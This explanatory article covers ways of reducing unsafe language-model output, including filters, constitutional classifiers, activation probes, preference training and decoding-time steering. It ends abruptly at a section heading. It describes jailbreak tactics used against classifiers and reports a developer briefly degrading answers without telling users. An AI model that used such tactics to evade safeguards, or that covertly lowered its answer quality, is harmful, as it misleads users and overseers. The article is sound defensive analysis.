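# Filters, steering and preference-training penalties for reducing unsafe language model output

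## How a language model produces text and where unsafe output can be stopped

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A chat assistant gives the network the user's question (the prompt) and returns the continuation as the response. The network learns from an enormous body of writing by people with many different goals, some of them not worth imitating (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A model trained this way can produce harmful as well as useful text.

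Developers have three main tools for reducing unsafe output. A filter is a separate check on the prompt, the response or both. Steering changes the model's token probabilities or its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as it writes, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Preference training changes the weights themselves, using pairs of responses labeled to show which is better. Some researchers also look for the training documents behind an unsafe response and use what they find in filtering, steering and preference training. The base model is the model before any of these methods are applied.

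### Tokens, probabilities and search

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the model. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its n tokens:

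$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Each term depends on the prompt and on every token already written.

The rule for picking a token is a separate choice, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes the common ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which can lead to a worse sentence. Suppose a model gives the opening "You" a probability of 0.5 and "To" 0.4, and the most likely next words are "can" after "You" (0.5) and "stop" after "To" (0.9). Greedy decoding writes "You can", with a joint probability of 0.25, and misses "To stop", with 0.36. Beam search keeps the K best partial responses at each step, extends each by every possible token, ranks the results and again keeps the best K. With K = 2, it would keep both openings and find "To stop". A K between 2 and 5 is usually enough. A developer can also subtract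 a penalty from the log-probability during the search, so that the ranking depends on more than likelihood.

Xiao and Zhu report that sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text. The software draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, usually from either the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold p (top-p). A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt safely on one run and unsafely on the next, so its safety on that prompt is a probability.

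### How a response turns unsafe

An unsafe completion is a model response that breaks a stated safety policy, whatever prompt produced it. A refusal is a response that declines the request. A false refusal occurs when a filter blocks or a model refuses a harmless request. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an unsafe completion out of a model despite its safety measures. Jailbreaks often make the request look benign, as *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

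Under the first definition, the label applies to the text of the response. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) apply this definition strictly in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on a filter that reads responses as they appear. A response that opens with an apology and then supplies the forbidden procedure counts as unsafe, and a refusal of a harmful request counts as safe. They call the first character of the earliest unsafe passage the onset. Everything before the onset may be unobjectionable. For instance, an opening line about preparing a chemical compound could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or detailed instructions, and nobody can tell which from the opening alone.

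In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the Sing Team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, tested how often responses that open safely become unsafe. The team took 500 prompts, each paired with a safe opening to a response, and had the model Ling-3.0-flash finish each response eight times. A second model judged about 12% of the endings unsafe. This figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because 350 of the openings came from responses that had originally become unsafe. Before Ling-3.0-flash continued each opening, a small classifier scored it using the model's internal activations. About 2% of the endings were unsafe for the openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43% for those with the highest. The judge probably mislabelled some endings, but such errors are unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. The activations therefore held some information about which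 safe-looking openings were more likely to lead to unsafe text.

Few unsafe responses start out safe in the data that researchers have collected. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in Lenin and colleagues' first training corpus, only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harmful part. These responses came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply from the first word, so the figure is weak evidence of how a carefully trained assistant fails.

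Risk also builds up over a conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety across many turns, uses the standard inequality that the chance of at least one unsafe response in T turns is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. With a risk of 1% per turn, the bound over fifty turns is 50%. If the turns are independent, the actual chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

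After its initial training, a language model continues the text it is given, whether or not the result answers the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The output correctly gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about a senator, an executive order and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Developers first fine-tune such a model on example answers. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one.

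From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the labels. If y<sub>w</sub> is the winning response and y<sub>l</sub> the losing one, then

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, people should prefer each one half the time, and if the rewards differ by 2, they should prefer the higher-reward response 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

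The last step trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

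This objective has an exact solution, in which Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal model is the reference model with its responses reweighted by reward. If one response earns 1 point more than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. No finite reward reduces a probability to zero, so the optimal model can still produce any unsafe response the reference model could, though that response may be extremely improbable.

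### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. They solve the last equation for r, which gives β log(π*/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term in Z(x). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula then contains nothing but language-model probabilities. Write Δ(y) for how far a response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model:

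$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Averaged over a dataset D of pairs, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

For example, the prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a running program. The better response explains the command, and the worse one is a short, mistaken refusal. The log-probabilities below are invented.

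| Response | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer (better) | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Refusal (worse) | −30 | −33 | −3 |

With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the start of training, when the model and its reference were identical, the expression was 0 and the loss was log 2, or 0.693. The size of each update also depends on a weight, which is larger the more wrongly the model ranks the pair. This weight has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−0.5), or 0.38.

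The loss has improved, but this exact refusal is still about 1,100 times (e⁷) as probable as this exact helpful answer. DPO rewards change relative to the reference model, which gave the refusal a much higher probability to begin with. The loss would also be 0.474 if the two log-probabilities had fallen to −43 and −36, making both responses less likely than before. Lambert reports that DPO does tend to lower the probability of both responses, and lowers the worse one's by more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear in none of the pairs, but the practical effect of this is not well understood.

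*TRACE* identifies a related weakness. The loss depends only on the sum over a whole response, so a model can reach a good margin through the wording of its first sentence while the probability of one dangerous step later on does not change.

Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used direct preference optimization or a variant of it. Preference training is now one of several training stages, which also include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

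### One harmless prompt through the system

The Python question is a well-known test for models that react to a single word such as "kill". It appears in *XSTest* (2023), a suite of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) prints a small Llama 2 model's answers to the question. The model refused after ordinary fine-tuning, citing "illegal or harmful activities", but explained the command after fine-tuning that had it reflect on the question first.

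Training is thus the earliest place to intervene, and it affects every later conversation. Even small choices in training can change how often a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples that contained either a stock apology and a reason for refusing or the reason alone. Without the apology, the share of safe *XSTest* prompts that the model answered rose from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A safety penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages unsafe text, also acts at this stage.

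A filter can check the user's question before it reaches the model. Xu and colleagues' system either returns a fixed refusal or passes the prompt on with a safety report in front of it as context for the model. A check at this point can use only the request, and its likely error in the Python case is a false refusal.

As the model generates each token, steering can shift the next-token distribution or the activations that produce it, and a streaming filter can cut off the response. Steering needs access to the model's internals or at least its probabilities, which a company renting someone else's model often lacks.

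The finished response offers the most evidence of whether it is unsafe. A filter can read all of it, or the developer can sample N responses and return the one that scores highest (best-of-N). But users expect text to appear as the model writes it. Lenin and colleagues point out that a verdict at the end may come after the user has read the harmful part, while holding back the whole text makes everyone wait. A filter may not need the whole response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers that saw the first 30% of a response achieved roughly 85–95% of their full-response score on a standard measure of how well they separate unsafe cases from safe ones. Because this score is an average, it can still be high when the classifiers miss the rare response that becomes unsafe only near the end.

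### The disagreement

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats training and run-time controls as complementary because training sets a model's default behaviour, run-time controls adapt it to circumstances that training could not foresee, and neither can replace the other. Few developers would dispute this, but they disagree about which method to rely on most when money, time and users' patience are limited. A filter is easy to update, but its usefulness depends on how well it recognises unsafe text. Steering can act before harmful text is written, but it relies on a guess about an unfinished response. Training has an effect that stays with the weights and needs no extra machinery at run time, but the reweighting formula above is one reason to doubt that it removes anything. Those who trace unsafe text to its source hope to improve filters, steering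 and training at once, if the tracing is reliable.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. An argument for stopping unsafe output at a particular point therefore needs both rates, measured on the same system, and the running cost of the protection.

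## The case for checking text with a separate classifier

A developer can use a second, usually smaller, model to check an assistant's prompts and responses. Supporters point out that attacks and policies keep changing, and that a small classifier is much quicker to retrain than the assistant. Developers can also test the classifier by itself on a fixed collection of texts. Adding it leaves the assistant's weights unchanged, so the assistant's answers to requests that pass the check stay the same.

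Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, lists the drawbacks of building the protection into the assistant: possible side effects on its performance, less freedom to patch it later, and a more complicated training process. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on successful attacks to make it resist them, but the resistance did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

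Using separate classifiers lets a developer offer one model with different restrictions for different users. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has classifiers covering attempts to copy the model's abilities, as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, for approved organisations, runs with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that the two perform effectively the same in sessions where no classifier intervenes on Fable 5. A developer who had trained the same restrictions into the weights would need to train and maintain two models.

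The claim about speed was also tested that month. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by June 30 the company had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that took "several weeks" and made the classifier less restrictive. Staff rewrote the rules on biology, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85%. Both documented updates took weeks, although supporters sometimes speak of days. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about,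 so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Sharma and colleagues begin with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing what the filter should permit and block. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without safety training then writes prompts and responses for every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. To change the policy, a developer edits the rules and runs the process again. Without the permitted categories, the filter blocks too many harmless requests.

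The team fine-tuned two language models on this material. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the response without the prompt. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole response will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the response.

One difficulty in training the output classifier is that each label describes a complete response, while the classifier has to make a prediction at every token. Sharma and colleagues first trained it on its separate prediction at each token, then gradually shifted to the highest prediction so far. This matches how the filter works in use, because later text cannot change the decision once the filter has stopped a response.

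Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered a reward of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

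A revised version was far less restrictive. It reduced the success rate of a large set of machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one of the test's eight questions and four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had help that a real attacker would lack, since an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

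Sharma and colleagues also compared filters with safety training, using a sample of the invited attackers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. This is strong evidence that the filters stopped harmful answers that safety training did not, but weaker evidence about the size of the difference, because the attackers had often reworded their questions until they were nearly harmless. That is probably why even the model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts.

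### Reading the response together with the prompt

Checking the prompt and the response separately can miss harm that is apparent only when they are read together. The response "Yes, the second one" could be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers exploited this weakness. Some scattered a request through a longer text so that no part of it looked harmful, and some had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

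Such disguises can also make the model's answers worse. The team tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the prompt and response together as the response grows. They didn't need a new training method. The existing input classifier worked well in this role, although running it on responses increased the filter's computation by half.

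To reduce computation, the team used a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. A flag from the small classifier leads only to a second check, so the developer can make that classifier oversensitive without annoying users. In the version the team tested, the small classifier passed on about 10% of traffic.

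A cascade can block only what its first stage flags, because nothing else reaches the second. If the small classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the large one catches 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. The small model may also be easier for an attacker to fool. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had raised this concern a year earlier, and added that good results on a fixed set of attacks would not resolve it.

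### A probe on the model's activations

The final design replaces the small classifier with something much cheaper. While Claude writes, it computes activations at every layer for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If φ<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, the probe's score is

$$z_t = v\cdot\phi_t + b$$

where training sets only the weights v and the constant b. The function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, and negative scores mean that the exchange is probably harmless. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost.

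A single odd token can produce a high score by accident. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of M tokens, a step they call logit smoothing:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +8, the average is about −1.4, so the exchange still counts as harmless. In use, the system instead keeps an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

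The loss function deals with the mismatch between whole-exchange labels and token-by-token predictions. Suppose two responses open with the same harmless sentence, and only one of them goes on to become harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% prediction throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. The softmax-weighted loss gives most of the weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest:

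$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The label for the whole exchange is y, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, which is −log σ(z̄<sub>t</sub>) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − σ(z̄<sub>t</sub>)) if it is not. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and the team set it to 1. The invented scores below, taken at four points in each exchange, show the effect.

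| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Ordinary average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless opening | −3, −3, +2, +3 | 1.57 | 0.08 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | −3, −3, −3, +3 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Harmful, and missed throughout | −3, −3, −3, −3 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

In the top row, the probe's scores stay low during the opening and rise when the harmful text begins, as they should for a streaming filter. The ordinary loss penalises the low early scores heavily, while the weighted loss hardly penalises them. The weighted loss penalises the false alarm in the middle row almost four times as much as the ordinary loss does, which makes sense because a single flag would cut off a harmless response. The weights always add up to one, so the weighted loss still penalises the probe in the bottom row for giving every token a low score.

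Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the running-maximum method from the first Constitutional Classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

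Recorded attacks are an easy test for a new filter, because the people who made them were trying to beat a different one. Researchers have disagreed about how well a probe would withstand direct attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suspected that it might do worse than a separate classifier, because it is part of the model being attacked. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues instead that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output.

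The production system uses both kinds of evidence. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, which leans towards harmful. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely than those of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

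### What the red-teaming counts can show

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to look for weaknesses in all four designs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table gives rates and 95% intervals per thousand queries.

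| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

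The final system has the lowest rate, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain. If attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution. Let λ be the expected number in 198,000 queries. The lower end of the interval is the λ at which the probability of finding one or more is 2.5%, so 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup> = 0.025 and λ = 0.025. The upper end is the λ at which the probability of finding one or none is 2.5%, so e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ = 5.57. Dividing both by 198 gives roughly 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries.

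That range includes 0.0187, the old system's rate. If the old and final systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. The evidence is somewhat better for the newer designs as a group, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old system. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about 4.5% of the time.

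Even these calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because one skilled person can send thousands of related queries and find several related weaknesses. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the attackers sample questions with marking guides. Better guidance should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but the new rewards paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

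The counts also leave out some of the people who attacked the systems. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the cascade answer every question in full detail, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. The counts therefore suggest only that the new designs are probably no weaker than the old one, though the cascade and the final system need much less compute. Anthropic's claim that the final system is the most robust it has tested may well be true, but one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is not enough to establish it.

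### What happens after a flag

A classifier produces a score, and the developer must decide what to do when the score is high. The usual choice is to refuse the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a Claude classifier declines a request, the developer's software receives a normal response marked as a refusal, along with the policy area concerned. The software can then send the request to another model.

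If the classifier flags text while the model is writing, the system can stop the response partway through. Claude has worked this way since its fourth generation, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so a delay in stopping can let more harmful text through. Sharma and colleagues found such a delay when one attacker seemed to have a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text correctly, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through before the response stopped. Testing the classifier by itself, which supporters cite as an advantage of this approach, would not have revealed the error.

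A milder option is to let the request through with a warning for the model, as Xu and colleagues' system does. A small guard model labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe, and the system refuses only the unsafe ones. The system reduced the success rate of one family of attacks, built from reusable templates, against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 75% to 14%. It did much less against attacks spread over several turns, whose success rate against Qwen3-Thinking fell from 100% to 69%. These figures combine the effects of the refusals and the warnings, so they do not show how much the warnings alone helped.

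The most recent option is to send flagged requests to a weaker model. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, these requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The weaker model's answer is meant to give an attacker little that was not already available, while still giving a user with a harmless question a good answer. A mistaken flag therefore does less damage, so the developer can set the classifier more strictly.

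Anthropic set the classifier strictly. During launch week, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The arrangement now varies by subject. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the current Fable 5.2, flagged requests about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. If users turn off the switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a flag without typing anything suspicious.

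Anthropic also briefly tried giving worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at building competing language models. It dropped the plan within days of the launch after researchers objected. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Users also can't notice and report mistakes when a safeguard is hidden, so the developer loses one way of learning that a filter needs correcting.

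### Guard models for other developers

Most developers can't build a system like Anthropic's, but they can use a guard model, a language model already trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on a single graphics processor. It has a middle label, "controversial", for doubtful requests, and each developer can decide how to treat them. HaloGuard 2.0, which checks the text of a response, and SingProbe, which checks the model's activations, correspond to Anthropic's two components. Both date from 2026. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, checks both prompts and responses, and a 2024 version also checks conversations about images.

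A developer can also have a general-purpose model investigate each prompt before deciding whether to block it. Xu and colleagues tested this with two models, which could call on tools such as keyword checks and toxicity classifiers. DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced the success rate of the template attacks on DeepSeek-R1 to 3%, compared with 14% for the small guard. The smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B did better against attacks that exploit long chains of reasoning, reducing their success rate from 93% to 24%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced it only to 54%. Since the ranking can reverse between kinds of attack, a developer choosing a guard needs to test it on the attacks that matter for the product.

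### Perfect filters and costly attacks

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient outside filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, and that filtering outputs can also be intractable. They accept that the model in their main proof may be contrived. Their conclusion applies to filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not directly cover a system that includes an activation probe.

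Supporters of filters reply, more practically, that an imperfect filter can still be useful. In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. To help with detection, it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

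Developers can make attacks harder by blocking more than the dangerous material. In July 2026, Anthropic described four kinds of request that its cybersecurity classifiers distinguish: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers block the first two and, as a safety margin, much of the third. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only material of little use in an attack. According to Anthropic, this happened in the Amazon case, since weaker public models could find the same software flaws.

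Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how the filter could affect a complicated project. Their best attacker got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If someone needs ten pieces of information and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The assumption of independence overstates the filter's protection, because attackers can retry a failed question and a technique that works on one question often works on the next.

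The harder problem for this reply is that one person may spend 100 hours finding a jailbreak, but anyone who reads the result can use it in minutes. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by including how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, alongside how much it helps, how widely it works and how much skill it takes to use. A filter's protection therefore depends partly on how soon the developer learns of a new attack and retrains the classifier. In the Amazon case, Anthropic announced its fix 18 days after the government's order, and it had withdrawn the model for most of that time.

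## The case for steering the model while it writes

Steering lets the model finish a response that a filter would have cut off. For example, a model that has begun to explain something dangerous might switch to a warning or a safer version of the topic. Supporters think this matters most when the safety check wrongly flags a harmless response, because a filter can block the whole answer, while steering may only change how it continues.

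Supporters of steering, like supporters of filters, want to avoid retraining the model whenever a safety policy changes. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, call such retraining costly and impractical. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, add that fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training and that developers must repeat it whenever they change the base model. Developers can also usually adjust the strength of steering, so they could steer the same model strongly in a homework helper for children and weakly in a tool for toxicologists.

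### Guidance from smaller models

Steering began with small models that guide a large one. GeDi (Krause et al., 2021) uses a small language model trained on text with labels such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". The small model calculates how likely each possible next token is under each label. GeDi then applies Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the text is non-toxic with each token, and uses this to reweight the large model's next-token probabilities.

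DExperts, by Liu and colleagues (2021), uses an "expert" fine-tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on undesirable text. If z is the large model's score for a token before softmax, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, the new score is

$$\tilde z=z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})$$

Suppose the expert scores one token 2 points higher than the anti-expert does, and both give another token the same score. With α = 1, the odds of the first token relative to the second rise by a factor of e², or about 7. With α = 2, they rise by a factor of about 55. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, points out that score differences like this one measure how strongly the expert prefers a token, but not whether the expert is confident at that point in the text.

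Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, adapted this approach to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned a copy of a small model on 36 harmful prompts with safe answers and 18 harmless prompts. The difference between the copy's scores and the original's then steers a much larger model. Unlike α in DExperts, the strength changes from token to token:

$$\tilde z_t=z_t+\alpha_t\,(z^{\text{safe}}_t-z^{\text{orig}}_t),\qquad \alpha_t=10\,(1-e^{-10d_t})\,e^{-0.05(t-1)}$$

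Here d<sub>t</sub> is the total difference between the probabilities that the two small models give to tokens typical of refusals. On a harmless prompt the two models mostly agree, so d<sub>t</sub> is close to 0 and the large model writes almost as usual. A d<sub>t</sub> of 0.1 gives a strength of 6.3 at the first token but only 0.04 at the hundredth. Wang and colleagues made the strength fade because many jailbreaks work by controlling the first few tokens of the response. Steering that fades offers little protection against a response that becomes unsafe later.

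Wang and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 68% to 1% on Qwen2-7B, and from 90% to 12% on a version of Llama 3 70B whose safety training other developers had removed. SafeDecoding, an earlier method with a fixed strength, left the rate on the Llama model at 71%. But they counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Their method makes such phrases more likely, so it would score well on this test even if some responses apologised and then complied. The drop is therefore good evidence that the method increases refusals, but weaker evidence that it reduces harmful text.

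The effect on ordinary answers varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, both Qwen2-7B and an 8B Llama 3 model stayed within a point of their original scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama model's score fell from 52% to 43%, while Qwen2-7B's fell by less than a point.

The small models also limit how much protection steering can give, because they produce little signal for harmful requests they fail to detect. Wang and colleagues also found that when the small and large models came from different families, they sometimes favoured different wordings for a refusal. The signal could then lower the probability of both wordings and let an unsafe token move up the ranking. This was rare in their tests.

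The strength of the steering is hard to set even when the models match. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), a 1.1-billion-parameter model steers a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Strong steering made the large model less useful, while weak steering did not give it the small model's safety behaviour. The method therefore switches between two ways of combining the models as the response develops.

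Other methods need no expert model. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2025) reranks candidate tokens by how close they are in meaning to a list of unwanted concepts, which requires no fine-tuning or extra data. *Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's ability to recognise danger in what it has already written, and corrects the response step by step.

### Predicting whether the finished response will be safe

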